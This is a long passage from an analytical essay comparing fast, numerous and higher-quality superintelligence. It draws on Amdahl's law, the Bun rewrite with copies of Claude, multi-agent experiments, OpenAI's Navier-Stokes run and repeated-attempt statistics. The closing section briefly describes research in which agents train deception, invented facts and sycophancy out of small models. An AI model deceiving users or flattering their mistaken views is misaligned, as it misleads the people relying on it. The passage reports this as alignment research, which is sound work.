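Some experiments suggest that chains of this kind matter in practice. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment on four sets of mathematics problems, in which models had a fixed number of tokens. The models did better when they used the tokens for one long piece of reasoning than when they wrote several short ones and took the most common answer. In another experiment, on hard science questions, this kind of voting stopped helping after a while, but longer reasoning kept helping until the model ran out of room for text.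 In a third, on controlling a simulated human body, doubling the number of layers in a network helped more than making its layers sixteen times as wide.

Liu and colleagues hypothesize from results like these that progress on reasoning, planning and simulation will require more sequential computation, not just more computation. The experiments support this, but less strongly than the theorems might suggest. Voting is a crude way to use copies, because they answer separately and never share their work. The claim that mathematical questions are sequential relies on their resemblance to the circuit problem, and a 96-layer model has more than enough layers for a school problem with six steps. Mathematicians also spend much of their time searching for an argument, and copies can divide that search even if the argument itself can't be divided.

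Liu and colleagues note that much of the recent progress in machine learning came from chips that do more at once. Such chips make it cheap to run more copies, but they do much less to speed up a single chain of thought. On present trends, then, collective superintelligence might be easier to build than speed superintelligence. Liu and colleagues suggest that, if the hypothesis is right, designers should also try to build processors that finish each step sooner.

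### What a fast mind has to wait for

The last column of the first table assumes that a project consists entirely of thinking. Most projects don't. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out what follows if only part of a job gets faster. If a share *p* of the original time speeds up by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

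Here *p* is a share of the time, not a number of processors. As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the gain approaches 1/(1 − *p*). If a tenth of a project can't go any faster, the gain can't exceed tenfold.

| Share that speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
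| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

If a drug takes ten years to develop, with nine spent thinking and one waiting for cells to grow, a mind a million times faster than a human's could develop it in a little over a year. If patient trials take six of the ten years, the same mind would still need about six years, a speedup of only about 1.7 times. In both cases, a mind a hundred times faster than a human's would finish almost as soon.

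The law is simple algebra, so the argument has to be about *p*, which can vary. A better researcher may need fewer experiments, and a richer one can run many at the same time. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster machines usually take on larger jobs, in which the part that can't speed up may be a smaller share of the total. But some waiting is sequential. A study that follows mice through five generations takes about a year, however many laboratories join in.

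Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered what intelligence has to wait for in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The essay imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei doesn't think that it could transform the world in days, and lists five things that would hold it back:

- The outside world has its own pace. Cells and animals grow at a certain speed, and an experiment often can't begin until the last one has finished.
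- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could not, in general, say much further ahead than we can how three bodies will move under each other's gravity.
- Humans impose constraints. Clinical trials take years partly because of the law, and people are often slow to change their habits.
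- The laws of physics can't be broken. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Most of these constraints have little to do with complexity theory, and they limit some forms of superintelligence more than others. Extra copies can run more experiments side by side if they have the equipment, but a faster mind can't make a mouse in an experiment grow faster. Chaos is the constraint most like an exponentially hard problem. If errors in a forecast grow tenfold every day, measuring the starting point a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only six days. Some of the human constraints bind only an AI that obeys the rules.

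Amodei thinks that intelligence will gradually find ways round many of these obstacles, for instance by inventing experiments that don't need a whole animal. He predicts that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, a tenfold gain. If the AI works a hundred times faster than we do, then under Amdahl's law that gain is possible only if about 91 per cent of the process speeds up with the AI. Amodei's figure is a judgement, not a measurement, and someone who thinks that biologists spend half their time waiting should expect much less. But even a limit of ten is not reassuring, because a century of medicine in a decade would be the fastest change in the history of the subject.

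### A year's programming in eleven days

Programming involves much less waiting than biology, so it is a good test of what copies can do. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest examples. Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust, a language that rules out many of the memory errors his team kept having to fix. He estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the program well about a year. With Claude, Anthropic's AI model, he did it in 11 days for about $165,000.

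Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern from one language to the other, and Claude wrote the answers down as a guide. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude divided up all 1,448, with up to about 64 working at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections.

According to the hourly log, the copies added about 796,000 lines of code on the first day, some of which they later replaced, and none of it worked yet. The compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, then reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies also divided up. Next they had to get the program to start before they could run the tests. In two days they reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23.

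So the project was very wide but also had some depth. Dozens of copies could work on different files within a stage, but the program had to compile before it could start, and start before anyone could test it. Writing the first draft took about one of the 11 days. If the copies had written it instantly, the project would still have taken about ten days, a speedup of only 10 per cent, as Amdahl's law predicts.

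Eleven days instead of a year is a speedup of about 33 times. The case is strong evidence that a large, useful engineering project can have enough separate parts to keep dozens of copies busy. But the year is Sumner's own estimate, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. We also can't tell how much of the speedup came from using many copies, since each copy writes faster than a person.

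The job was unusually easy to share, too. The old program specified what every part of the new one should do, and the team could run the existing tests, with more than a million checks, on either version. Even so, the new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. A team that designs a new kind of program has no old version to copy and has to decide what the tests should be. Its members may have to settle one question before they can ask the next, so I expect a smaller gain there, though the Bun project gives no figure for it.

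### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25 per cent who said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent also said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

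We should expect this if AI speeds up one stage and not the next. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests eight, and its backlog grows by twelve a month instead of two. The extra ideas help because the scientists can choose the best eight out of twenty, but they won't get twice as many results.

Checking AI's output also takes time. Mihai Codreanu told Hall that, of the scientists who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saving on checking. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking keeps about five. The amount of work depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

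The survey can't show how much faster science is going, because it asked scientists for their impressions and didn't count discoveries. It also recruited them through online panels, so it may include too many who use AI a lot. A growing backlog doesn't mean that AI has failed to help, either. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics who use ChatGPT, found that 98 per cent of its survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents may well be right, since under Amdahl's law the stages that don't improve limit the overall gain but don't prevent it.

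A backlog could also have two different causes. There may be too few laboratories, in which case more equipment and robots would shorten the queue, just as more processors reduce *W*/*p*. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that so far robots can mostly do only some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that automated laboratories can be extremely expensive. These are serious obstacles, but money and engineering may overcome them. The other possible cause is depth: each experiment may take a long time and depend on the one before, and more laboratories would not shorten that sequence. The survey doesn't separate the two causes, so we can't tell from it how much of the present delay would remain if a superintelligence had all the laboratories it wanted.

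## How well do many copies work together?

The Bun rewrite used dozens of copies of Claude at once, but a collective superintelligence might have millions of members. Whether such a group could outperform the best human organisations depends on how many copies the world's chips can run and how much the group loses to coordination.

### How many workers could the chips support?

Li, of the research group Epoch AI, estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Li based the estimate on chip sales and an index of how well chips run AI models. Raw computing power grew only 2.6 times, so each unit of it could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

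Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many full-time employees AI agents could match in hours worked. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because a shortage of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They calculate how many chips the memory would supply and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. With the most capable models, the agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion employees.

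These numbers are so large partly because agents work around the clock. A week has 168 hours and a working week about 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees, and the range for the best models corresponds to about 33 million to 167 million agents. The estimate also assumes that all the chips run agents. If only a fifth of them did, the range would fall to between 28 million and 140 million employees.

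The biggest assumption is that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an earlier estimate, shows how much the result depends on how agents' work is converted into people's. It assumed that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens, and by that measure the same output equals that of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

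In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own office. None met its standard for an employee, so these figures don't measure how many people AI could replace today. They suggest, though, that if a model met that standard, its owners could soon run tens of millions of copies, and a shortage of copies would not limit a collective superintelligence.

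### Why planning for a group is hard

Suppose two robots are searching a burning building and can't talk to each other. Each sees only its own corridor, but the best move for one depends on what the other has found. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) analyzes how hard it is to write the robots' instructions in advance. In the paper's model, each agent receives its own observation at every step and chooses an action. The combined actions change the state of the world with known probabilities and earn a single reward for the whole team. The problem is to decide whether any set of instructions earns at least a given total reward on average.

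| Who has to act | Difficulty of the planning problem |
|---|---|
| One agent that sees everything | P-complete |
| One agent that sees only part of the situation | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents that each see a different part | NEXP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers think some of them are outside P. NEXP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in exponential time, and some of these are provably outside P. So no polynomial-time method can solve the robots' problem, whether or not P = NP. Bernstein and colleagues expect that any exact method will take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

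Counting a robot's possible instructions shows where a double exponential might come from. If a robot receives one of two signals at each step, it may have seen any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences after ten steps. Its instructions must name an action for each sequence. With two possible actions, there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, ways to write the instructions for the tenth step alone. A single robot has just as many possible instructions, but it can work out how likely each state of the world is and act on that. A robot with a partner also has to allow for what the partner may have seen and will therefore do.

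The proof uses a puzzle about tiling an enormous square floor, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The environment picks two positions at random and shows only one to each agent, who then names a tile. The team loses a point if the positions are the same and the tiles differ, or if the positions are neighbours and the tiles don't fit. The agents can be sure of losing no points only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole floor, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete.

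This theorem is about finding perfect plans in the worst case, so it has the same limits as an NP-hardness theorem. It also assumes that the agents can't fully share what they see. If they could share everything instantly and freely, they could plan as a single agent, and the problem would belong in the second row of the table, where it is hard even without dividing the work.

### How much do they have to say?

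Communication complexity, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, is the study of how many bits agents must exchange to solve a problem when each has only part of the input. Suppose two agents hold files of *n* bits each and want to know for certain whether the files are identical. They must exchange at least *n* bits. With fewer, there would be fewer possible conversations than files, so two different files, *x* and *y*, would lead to the same conversation when both agents held *x* and when both held *y*. If one agent held *x* and the other *y*, that same conversation would take place, and they would wrongly conclude that their files matched.

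For one-gigabyte files, that means 8 billion bits. But if the agents accept a chance of error below one in a trillion, they can do it with fewer than 200 bits. One agent picks a random prime number of up to 79 bits, divides its file, read as a number, by that prime, and sends the prime and the remainder. The other divides its own file by the same prime and compares the remainders.

Random choices don't always reduce communication so much. If two agents have diaries with *n* slots each and want to know whether they are ever free at the same time, the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to *n*, even if they accept a small chance of error. Still, a year of half-hour slots comes to only 17,520 bits, about as much as a page of text. The agents never need to exchange much more than the contents of one diary, because one can always send its whole diary to the other. For machines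 with fast connections, these limits matter mainly when the inputs are huge or there are very many agents.

The same theorems apply to human organisations. No company has calculated the best joint plan for its staff, yet many do well. Shared rules reduce the need to communicate, as when drivers all keep to one side of the road instead of negotiating with everyone they meet. Hierarchy also reduces it. If 10,000 people all had to keep in touch with each other, there would be about 50 million links. If everyone except the head reports to one manager, there are 9,999, and with ten people under each manager the head is at most four steps from anyone. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests that designers of AI systems learn from how firms grow, including the point at which growth starts to make a firm less efficient.

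This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems rule out large groups of AIs, but it shows only that such a group could work about as well as a company. Bostrom's definition requires a collective superintelligence to do far better, so copies would need some advantage over human employees.

### What changes when the members are copies?

One advantage of copies is their shared training. They start with the same conventions, and each can guess what another would do by considering what it would do itself. In the tiling puzzle, two copies with the same instructions always name the same tile for the same position, so they satisfy one of the conditions without communicating. They still have to find a valid tiling, which is the hard part.

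Sending messages between copies also takes little compute, but reading them can take a lot. If 1,000 agents each write a 1,000-token report and everyone reads everyone else's, the group reads about a billion tokens. A large group of AIs will therefore probably need managers and summaries, though it may need fewer than a human organization does.

Copies may also share aims. Companies put a lot of effort into making sure that employees work for the company and not just for their own careers, and copies that all wanted the same thing could make most of that effort unnecessary. But copies with different instructions may pursue conflicting goals, and a copy assigned to defend one department's budget may argue for it as stubbornly as a person would.

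The main disadvantage of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer misses one error in ten, three independent reviewers will all miss the same error only one time in a thousand. Three copies with exactly the same blind spots will miss one error in ten, just as a single copy would. Real copies fall somewhere in between because a model's output is partly random. Maier mentions a study of 936 AI scientists in which agents built on the same models did share blind spots when they reviewed text. A company with varied staff has some protection against shared blind spots, but a collective of copies may have to mix different models to get it.

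### Experiments with small teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using up to four agents. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and another program joined their answers. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results. Members of a decentralised team debated each other, and a hybrid team had a coordinator as well as some direct discussion. The researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept the tools and prompts the same and allowed a team no more rounds of work in total than a single agent.

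They tried 260 combinations of model, team and test. The table gives average success rates.

| Test | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Typed commands to a computer | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

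On average, using a team instead of one agent changed performance by −0.3 per cent, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read news about regulation, another could read the company's filings, and a third could look at its operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. In Minecraft, one agent can make a wall from diorite, a type of rock, in three steps. It looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place, and makes the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent and had a second check a list of materials that everyone could already see, so only the third did anything useful. Extra workers don't shorten a chain of steps that must be done in order, as one would expect from Brent's bound. Here they also made the result worse, because the team used up its budget on messages.

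Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. I would not put much weight on the exact figure. Office tasks are an exception in their own data, and their statistical model explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out cases. Teams may also remain useful as models improve, because a team of better agents can take on harder tasks, at which a single agent still mostly fails.

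Teams were also expensive. To reach the same performance as a single agent, they needed between 1.6 times as many tokens, for independent teams, and 6.2 times as many, for hybrid ones. *PACE* (2026) explains part of this with a formula. Suppose *K* agents talk for *T* rounds and have *B* tokens between them. If agent *k* needs *C*ₖ tokens for its instructions and the record of the conversation, the number left for thinking on each turn is

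(*B* − Σ*C*ₖ) / (*K* × *T*),

or zero if the overhead uses up the whole budget. With 10,000 tokens and an overhead of 500 per agent, a single agent that answers in one turn has 9,500 tokens to think with. Four agents who talk for three rounds have about 667 each per turn.

A team may do better than a single agent because its members work together or because they use more computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single agents and teams that use equal numbers of thinking tokens, on questions that require putting several facts together. The single agent did as well or better across three families of models and five kinds of team, except when something sufficiently impaired its use of the text it was given. This is strong evidence against using teams for this kind of question, but someone with plenty of chips and little time might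 still prefer a team.

Larger teams run into a problem that Fred Brooks described in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), a book about why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had between one and 32 agents build the same web applications, such as an online shop. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they call the optimum. That seems the wrong measure for a customer who wants one shop, since the total number of tokens kept rising with team size and was therefore lowest with one agent. Still, doubling the team less than doubled the total below eight agents and more than doubled it above eight. Wu and colleagues then tried an arrangement that Brooks had recommended, in which specialists communicate mostly through a coordinator. It produced work of competitive quality with a similar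 number of tokens, but took longer.

More hardware doesn't remove the need to think between experiments, either. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that runs machine-learning experiments. Each experiment ran 1.52 times as fast with two graphics chips as with one, and 2.18 times as fast with four. The speedup was less than proportional because the agents' reasoning took just as long. These figures roughly fit Amdahl's law if the chips can share about 70 per cent of the work, in which case no number of chips would make an experiment more than about 3.3 times as fast.

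All these experiments used small teams, and most used models that are now old. They show that adding agents can easily make results worse, but not what happens when a company puts thousands of stronger agents on a problem that suits them.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI did this in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether smooth motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, along with a version for the proof-checking program Lean. The proof covers a fluid under a smooth outside force, which the prize rules allow.

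According to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026), OpenAI divided the agents in the run into groups that could talk among themselves, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The groups tried different approaches. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Their result looked promising, so OpenAI moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to collect the best partial results from each group, and put them into later prompts for the others. Eventually, about 10,000 agents worked at the same time. They had a proof 88 hours after the start, and writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

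The agents sent 2.7 million messages, roughly 270 each, and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have spent most of their time working rather than talking. Epoch AI has two rates for converting GPT-5's tokens into human working time. The agents used a different model, but at those rates their 130 billion tokens equal somewhere between 65 and 2,200 years of work for one person, which is longer than a career even at the low end.

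It is harder to say how much the number of agents mattered. If all 10,000 had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done as much work as one agent in a hundred years. But OpenAI has not reported a comparison with, say, 1,000 agents, which might have found the proof in a week, or in the same four days. Each extra researcher usually contributes less than the last, and the rate of that decline is an important number in forecasts of AI progress. Some of the success may also have come from making many attempts and recognising a correct one, which takes little teamwork.

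The credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had already proved a breakdown for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, with help from Claude and Codex. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which it says was one of its reasons for trying the problems. It later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster said he had put drafts into Codex, and asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from them. He did not accuse the company of copying, and said he didn't know what its model had done. After an investigation, OpenAI replied that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training, and that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work.

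Awan finds no basis for saying that OpenAI copied the proof, which seems fair on the evidence so far. But the rumour may have helped OpenAI by suggesting that problems of this kind could be solved. OpenAI also chose what the agents would work on. The run therefore shows what a very large group of copies can do with some direction from people, but is weaker evidence about a group that has to choose its own problems.

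### 457 lemmas and no answer

On 22 November 2026, the design-tool company Brilliant started a public project that set AI agents to work on P versus NP, on a website where anyone can watch. After about twenty hours, Maier reports, the project had 117 agents, 457 lemmas (small results on the way to a larger one) that Lean had checked, and five claims that the agents had refuted. The agents had not settled P versus NP.

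Thirty of the agents lead six lines of attack and direct the other 87. Some agents debate ideas in ordinary language, and others write the steps that survive in Lean. One team looks only for counterexamples, and another compares each new approach with three known barriers, which are theorems showing that whole families of methods can't settle the question. Outsiders can claim a step and try to prove it, and 38 of them had proved 48 steps by the first morning.

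Most of the checked lemmas restate known facts or concern very restricted cases. A typical one is that in a circuit of the smallest possible size, a certain kind of wire can feed at most two gates. None of the six approaches had reached even its first major milestone. Maier points out that we can't predict much about the hundredth day of such a project from the first, and that the number of lemmas doesn't measure how much work is left. The project also used only 117 agents, far fewer than OpenAI's 10,000, so the contrast between the two projects doesn't show that large groups can't help solve P versus NP.

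### Why proofs are easy to share

Both projects had an advantage that most organisations lack, because a lemma in Lean has an exact statement and an agent can use it without reading its proof. Two agents can even work on two lemmas at the same time when the second depends on the first. The agent working on the second lemma assumes that the first is true, and if it turns out to be false, only the work that relied on it is lost. A chain of reasoning that one mind would have to follow from beginning to end can therefore be split into separate jobs.

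Lean also means that agents don't have to trust each other. It rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it, so a blind spot that all the agents share can't let a wrong proof through. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, mistakes caused about 17 times as much extra work in independent teams as in a single agent, but only about four times as much when a coordinator checked the results. (The final error rates differed much less, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.) Lean does that checking almost perfectly and with little computation, and agents can share a result by sending its statement and a proof that passes.

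But someone still has to find a set of lemmas that together would settle the problem. OpenAI's agents had a promising result on the Euler equations to build on, while nobody has a convincing outline of a proof that P ≠ NP. Lean can't check whether a lemma is useful, or whether its formal statement means what its author intended. In the public project other agents make those judgements, so they can still all miss the same mistake.

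Few other kinds of work have a checker like Lean. Even the Bun team's tests let some faults through. A company that asked ten thousand copies to design its next product, or a government that asked them to draft a budget, would have no exact statement of what each copy had to deliver and no program to check the parts. Either would still have to pay for meetings, managers and reviewers, as organisations do now, though perhaps much less.

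## Can speed and numbers make up for a lack of quality?

Suppose the critics are right that no machine will ever think much better than the best human scientists. If enough speed and enough copies can achieve whatever a better mind would, this limit protects us very little, because machines can still become faster and more numerous. If speed and copies can't do this, some problems will stay out of reach however many fast, human-level minds work on them, and arguments about AI that rely only on speed and copies are weaker than they look.

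### What each form can do, and what it can build

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, or what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes what it can do with anything it builds. Since each of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two, he concludes that all three have the same indirect reach. Humanity also has it if we can build any form of superintelligence, although any of the three would build the others sooner than we would.

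Bostrom finds the direct reach of the three forms harder to compare. He thinks there may be no definite order, since the answer depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how much better the quality superintelligence thinks. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence is best at long chains of steps, and a collective one is best at tasks that divide into parts or need many different skills. He considers quality superintelligence the most capable form in a vague sense, because it could solve problems that for practical purposes the other two can't solve directly. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and Bostrom asks whether an office building full of hack writers could have written anything as good.

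The claim about indirect reach assumes that somebody finds the design for a better mind. A million engineers who can't solve a hard problem may also not see how to build a mind that could. The best reply on Bostrom's behalf is that natural selection produced human minds without any insight, through a vast number of small changes that were each tested. But if minds can't be much better in quality than ours, speed and numbers can't produce a much better one, and the remaining question is what they can do directly.

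### Are all minds that can explain things equal?

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computing, denies that anything other than speed and memory limits what people can understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to create any explanation that any other mind could create. He models this on the universality of computers, which means that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. On his view, if a superior mind has a thought that we can't follow, we lack only speed or memory, and technology can give us more of both.

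Branwen answers a similar argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. An ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has existed or ever will. The understanding would also be in the notebooks rather than the ant, and somebody would have had to teach the ant to use them.

Deutsch could reply that people, unlike ants, are universal explainers. The point about the notebooks isn't decisive either, since a physicist can understand a long proof without holding all of it in mind. But the point about time is a good one. The computer that tries every delivery route and the one that uses the subset method are both universal, but for 40 cities only the second would finish in practice. Although this is a difference in speed, no faster machine that anyone could build would make up for it.

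Deutsch would say that a slow mind can discover the better method, as people did in the 1960s. That may be true, but universality sets no limit on how long the discovery takes. His claim is about indirect reach, so quality could still make an enormous difference in any particular century. The claim also shouldn't much reassure anyone who fears powerful AI, because a universal explainer that ran a million times faster than we do would be a speed superintelligence.

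### Chimpanzees and physicists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of the dangers of AI, is among those who argue that no number of chimpanzees would equal one physicist. Although a chimpanzee's brain is roughly a third the size of ours and has much the same structure, a million chimpanzees with a million years would not discover general relativity. Speeding up their brains wouldn't help either, a point Vinge made about a dog's mind. If a quality superintelligence were as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, no number of humans could match it.

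The argument does show that numbers can't replace an ability that is completely missing. It is less clear that humans lack any ability in the way that chimpanzees lack language. Language and writing let people build on each other's results, so a physicist is partly the product of thousands of years of collective work. Someone who grew up alone, without language, would not discover general relativity either. The argument therefore compares animals that can pass on very little with a person who has inherited the knowledge of many others. Copies of a human-level AI could pass on their results at least as well as we do.

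The history of science might show whether more people can replace better ones. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists rose by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. The commenter concluded that adding more scientists achieves almost nothing, because the scientific community can't absorb most of what it already produces.

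A physicist who works on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, gave a different explanation. The first experiment needed little more than a flake of graphene and a few wires, and it won a Nobel Prize. A few years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean sheets without letting them touch in the wrong places. If the easy discoveries come first, keeping up the same rate of progress may take ever more scientists. The physicist doubted that science would progress at today's rate with only as many scientists as there were in the 1700s, which seems a strong objection. But both explanations fit the figures, so the history doesn't settle how well a larger number of scientists can replace talent.

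### How many attempts does it take?

We can make the question more precise by asking how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Suppose the probability is *q*. If *N* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ᴺ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

If a mind solves a certain problem only once in a thousand attempts (*q* = 0.001), its chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is 99.3 per cent. A much better mind, which solves the problem half the time, is only as likely to succeed in one attempt as the weaker mind is in 693.

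| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 1,000 attempts | 5,000 attempts | A million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 0.5% | 63% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0000001% | 0.0000005% | 0.0001% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chimpanzees trying to discover general relativity belong in the bottom row, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter. A monkey typing at random on a 27-key keyboard has about a one in 6 × 10²⁵ chance of producing "to be or not to be" on each attempt. A million monkeys, each making one attempt a second, would need nearly two trillion years to make 6 × 10²⁵ attempts.

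The formula is only useful if someone can recognise the successful attempt. Among 5,000 attempts with *q* = 0.001, about five are right and 4,995 are wrong. A checker that accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones will accept about 55 answers, of which only five are right. Making more attempts doesn't improve that ratio. For nine out of ten accepted answers to be right, the checker must accept no more than about one wrong answer in 9,000.

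The attempts also have to be independent. If a model solves one in a thousand problems of some kind, it may have a small chance of solving each one, in which case more attempts will help. Or it may always solve the same problem and always fail on the other 999, in which case more attempts won't help. The average success rate is the same in both cases.

A checker helps even more if it can test partial results. Suppose a solution needs ten ideas, and an attempt at any one of them succeeds one time in ten. The chance of getting all ten at once is one in ten billion. But if the checker can confirm each idea separately, each takes about ten attempts, and the whole solution takes about a hundred. Natural selection worked this way, and so did OpenAI's agents when they proved a theorem lemma by lemma.

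### What extra attempts have bought since 2024

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), by Bradley Brown and colleagues, was an early measurement of how much repeated attempts help a language model. With one attempt at each of a set of faults in real software, the model repaired 15.9 per cent. With 250 attempts at each, at least one attempt passed the tests for 56 per cent of the faults. The best system of the time repaired 43 per cent with a single attempt at each. But when the researchers had no automatic checker and chose among answers by majority vote, the benefit levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

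Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that uses more computation with the same model, solved two more, but at $1,888 it cost about 50 times as much. A system built on Kimi K3, a weaker model, cost about $2,000, and everything it submitted contained major errors.

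In the previous round, ProofCouncil had solved seven problems for $3,200. A better model now solved seven on its own for about a ninetieth of the price. These comparisons are rough, because each round uses only ten problems and they may differ in difficulty. Still, they suggest that a modestly better model can help as much as a great deal of extra computation, and that spending $2,000 does not always make up for using a weaker model.

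*GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, describes a harder test with 68 unsolved problems like those the mathematician Paul Erdős was famous for posing. Astra solved two in its official run, and repeated attempts costing over $220,000 raised the total to five. If each attempt had a two-in-68 chance of solving any given problem, about two dozen attempts at each would have solved half of them. The chances were probably very unequal, with a few problems just beyond what the model could do in one attempt and most far beyond it.

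### When a program can keep score

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, is a good place to compare work with a checker and work without one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for ways to train ten faults out of small language models. The faults included deception, inventing facts and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score from a separate program, and tried again. The agents could read each other's results.

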